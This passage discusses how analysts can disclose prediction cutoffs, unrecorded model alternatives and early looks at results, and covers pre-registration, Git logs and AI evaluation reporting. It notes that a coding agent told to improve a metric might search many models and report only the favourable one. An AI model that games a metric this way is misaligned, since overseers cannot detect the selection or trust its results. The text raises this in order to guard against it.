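An analyst who publishes a full set of thirteen scores without first saying which attacker they expected has made no prediction, and can always point to the highest score afterwards. The original cutoff should therefore be clearly marked in the set.

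### What disclosure cannot do

Readers may remember only the better number. Somebody summarising the model report in one sentence will be tempted to write that the model was right about 11 of 12 systems, and people who repeat the summary may drop the words "post hoc". ATLAS gave the 750 GeV signal a global significance of about two standard deviations from the start, yet physicists wrote some 500 papers about it before it disappeared. Many of them knew the signal was weak and thought it worth exploring anyway, so the papers don't prove that they ignored the global figure. But the episode does suggest that printing a modest number beside an exciting one will do little to dampen interest. The analyst can at least put the original score in the title or the first sentence, and never print the revised score without it.

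A more serious problem is that nobody can disclose alternatives they did not record. An analyst who tried thirty adversary models and wrote down four may have forgotten the rest, and readers would then correct for four models instead of thirty.

A dishonest analyst could deliberately leave out the other models they tried, and an audit might not catch it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens when somebody trains many equally accurate models and publishes the one that gives the answer they want. In a case study of California wildfires, this kind of search could reverse the estimated effect of climate change. An auditor who receives the data and code for the published model will not notice anything wrong, because running the code produces exactly that model. Similarly, anybody who checks the cutoff at system 7 against the twelve outcomes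 will get 11, however many other models the analyst tried.

Chou and colleagues find that an auditor can identify this kind of selection only if the developer registered a plan for the search beforehand and also hands over the data and code. The auditor can then check whether the plan would have produced the published model. They assume that developers will avoid outright lies, because the penalties are severe, but will willingly describe a self-serving choice as "model search". They also warn that a coding agent told to improve a metric might search in this way without anybody intending to mislead. An analyst who uses such an agent to revise an adversary model should save a log of every version it tries.

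Goos recommends keeping a public log of every change in Git, a system that stores successive versions of files. This makes it harder to forget an alternative, but Goos accepts that it cannot stop people from lying about what they had already seen. Serval points out that the author's own computer sets the dates in Git, and that a file's hash proves the file has not changed but not when somebody wrote it. An outside registry is safer for the original predictions because it supplies the date.

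Serval also discloses who looked at early results and when. People read the results of one experiment three times while a second was still running, and the paper gives the approximate time of each reading and how much of the second experiment was complete. Readers have to take this on trust, but a specific statement like this is easier to challenge than a general assurance that nobody looked.

Public reports of AI tests usually contain much less. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the model and benchmark combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the combinations, only one organisation had reported a result. The reporting format they propose covers information in published documents and leaves commitments made before a test to preregistration systems, so an analyst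 using it would still need to register the original predictions elsewhere.
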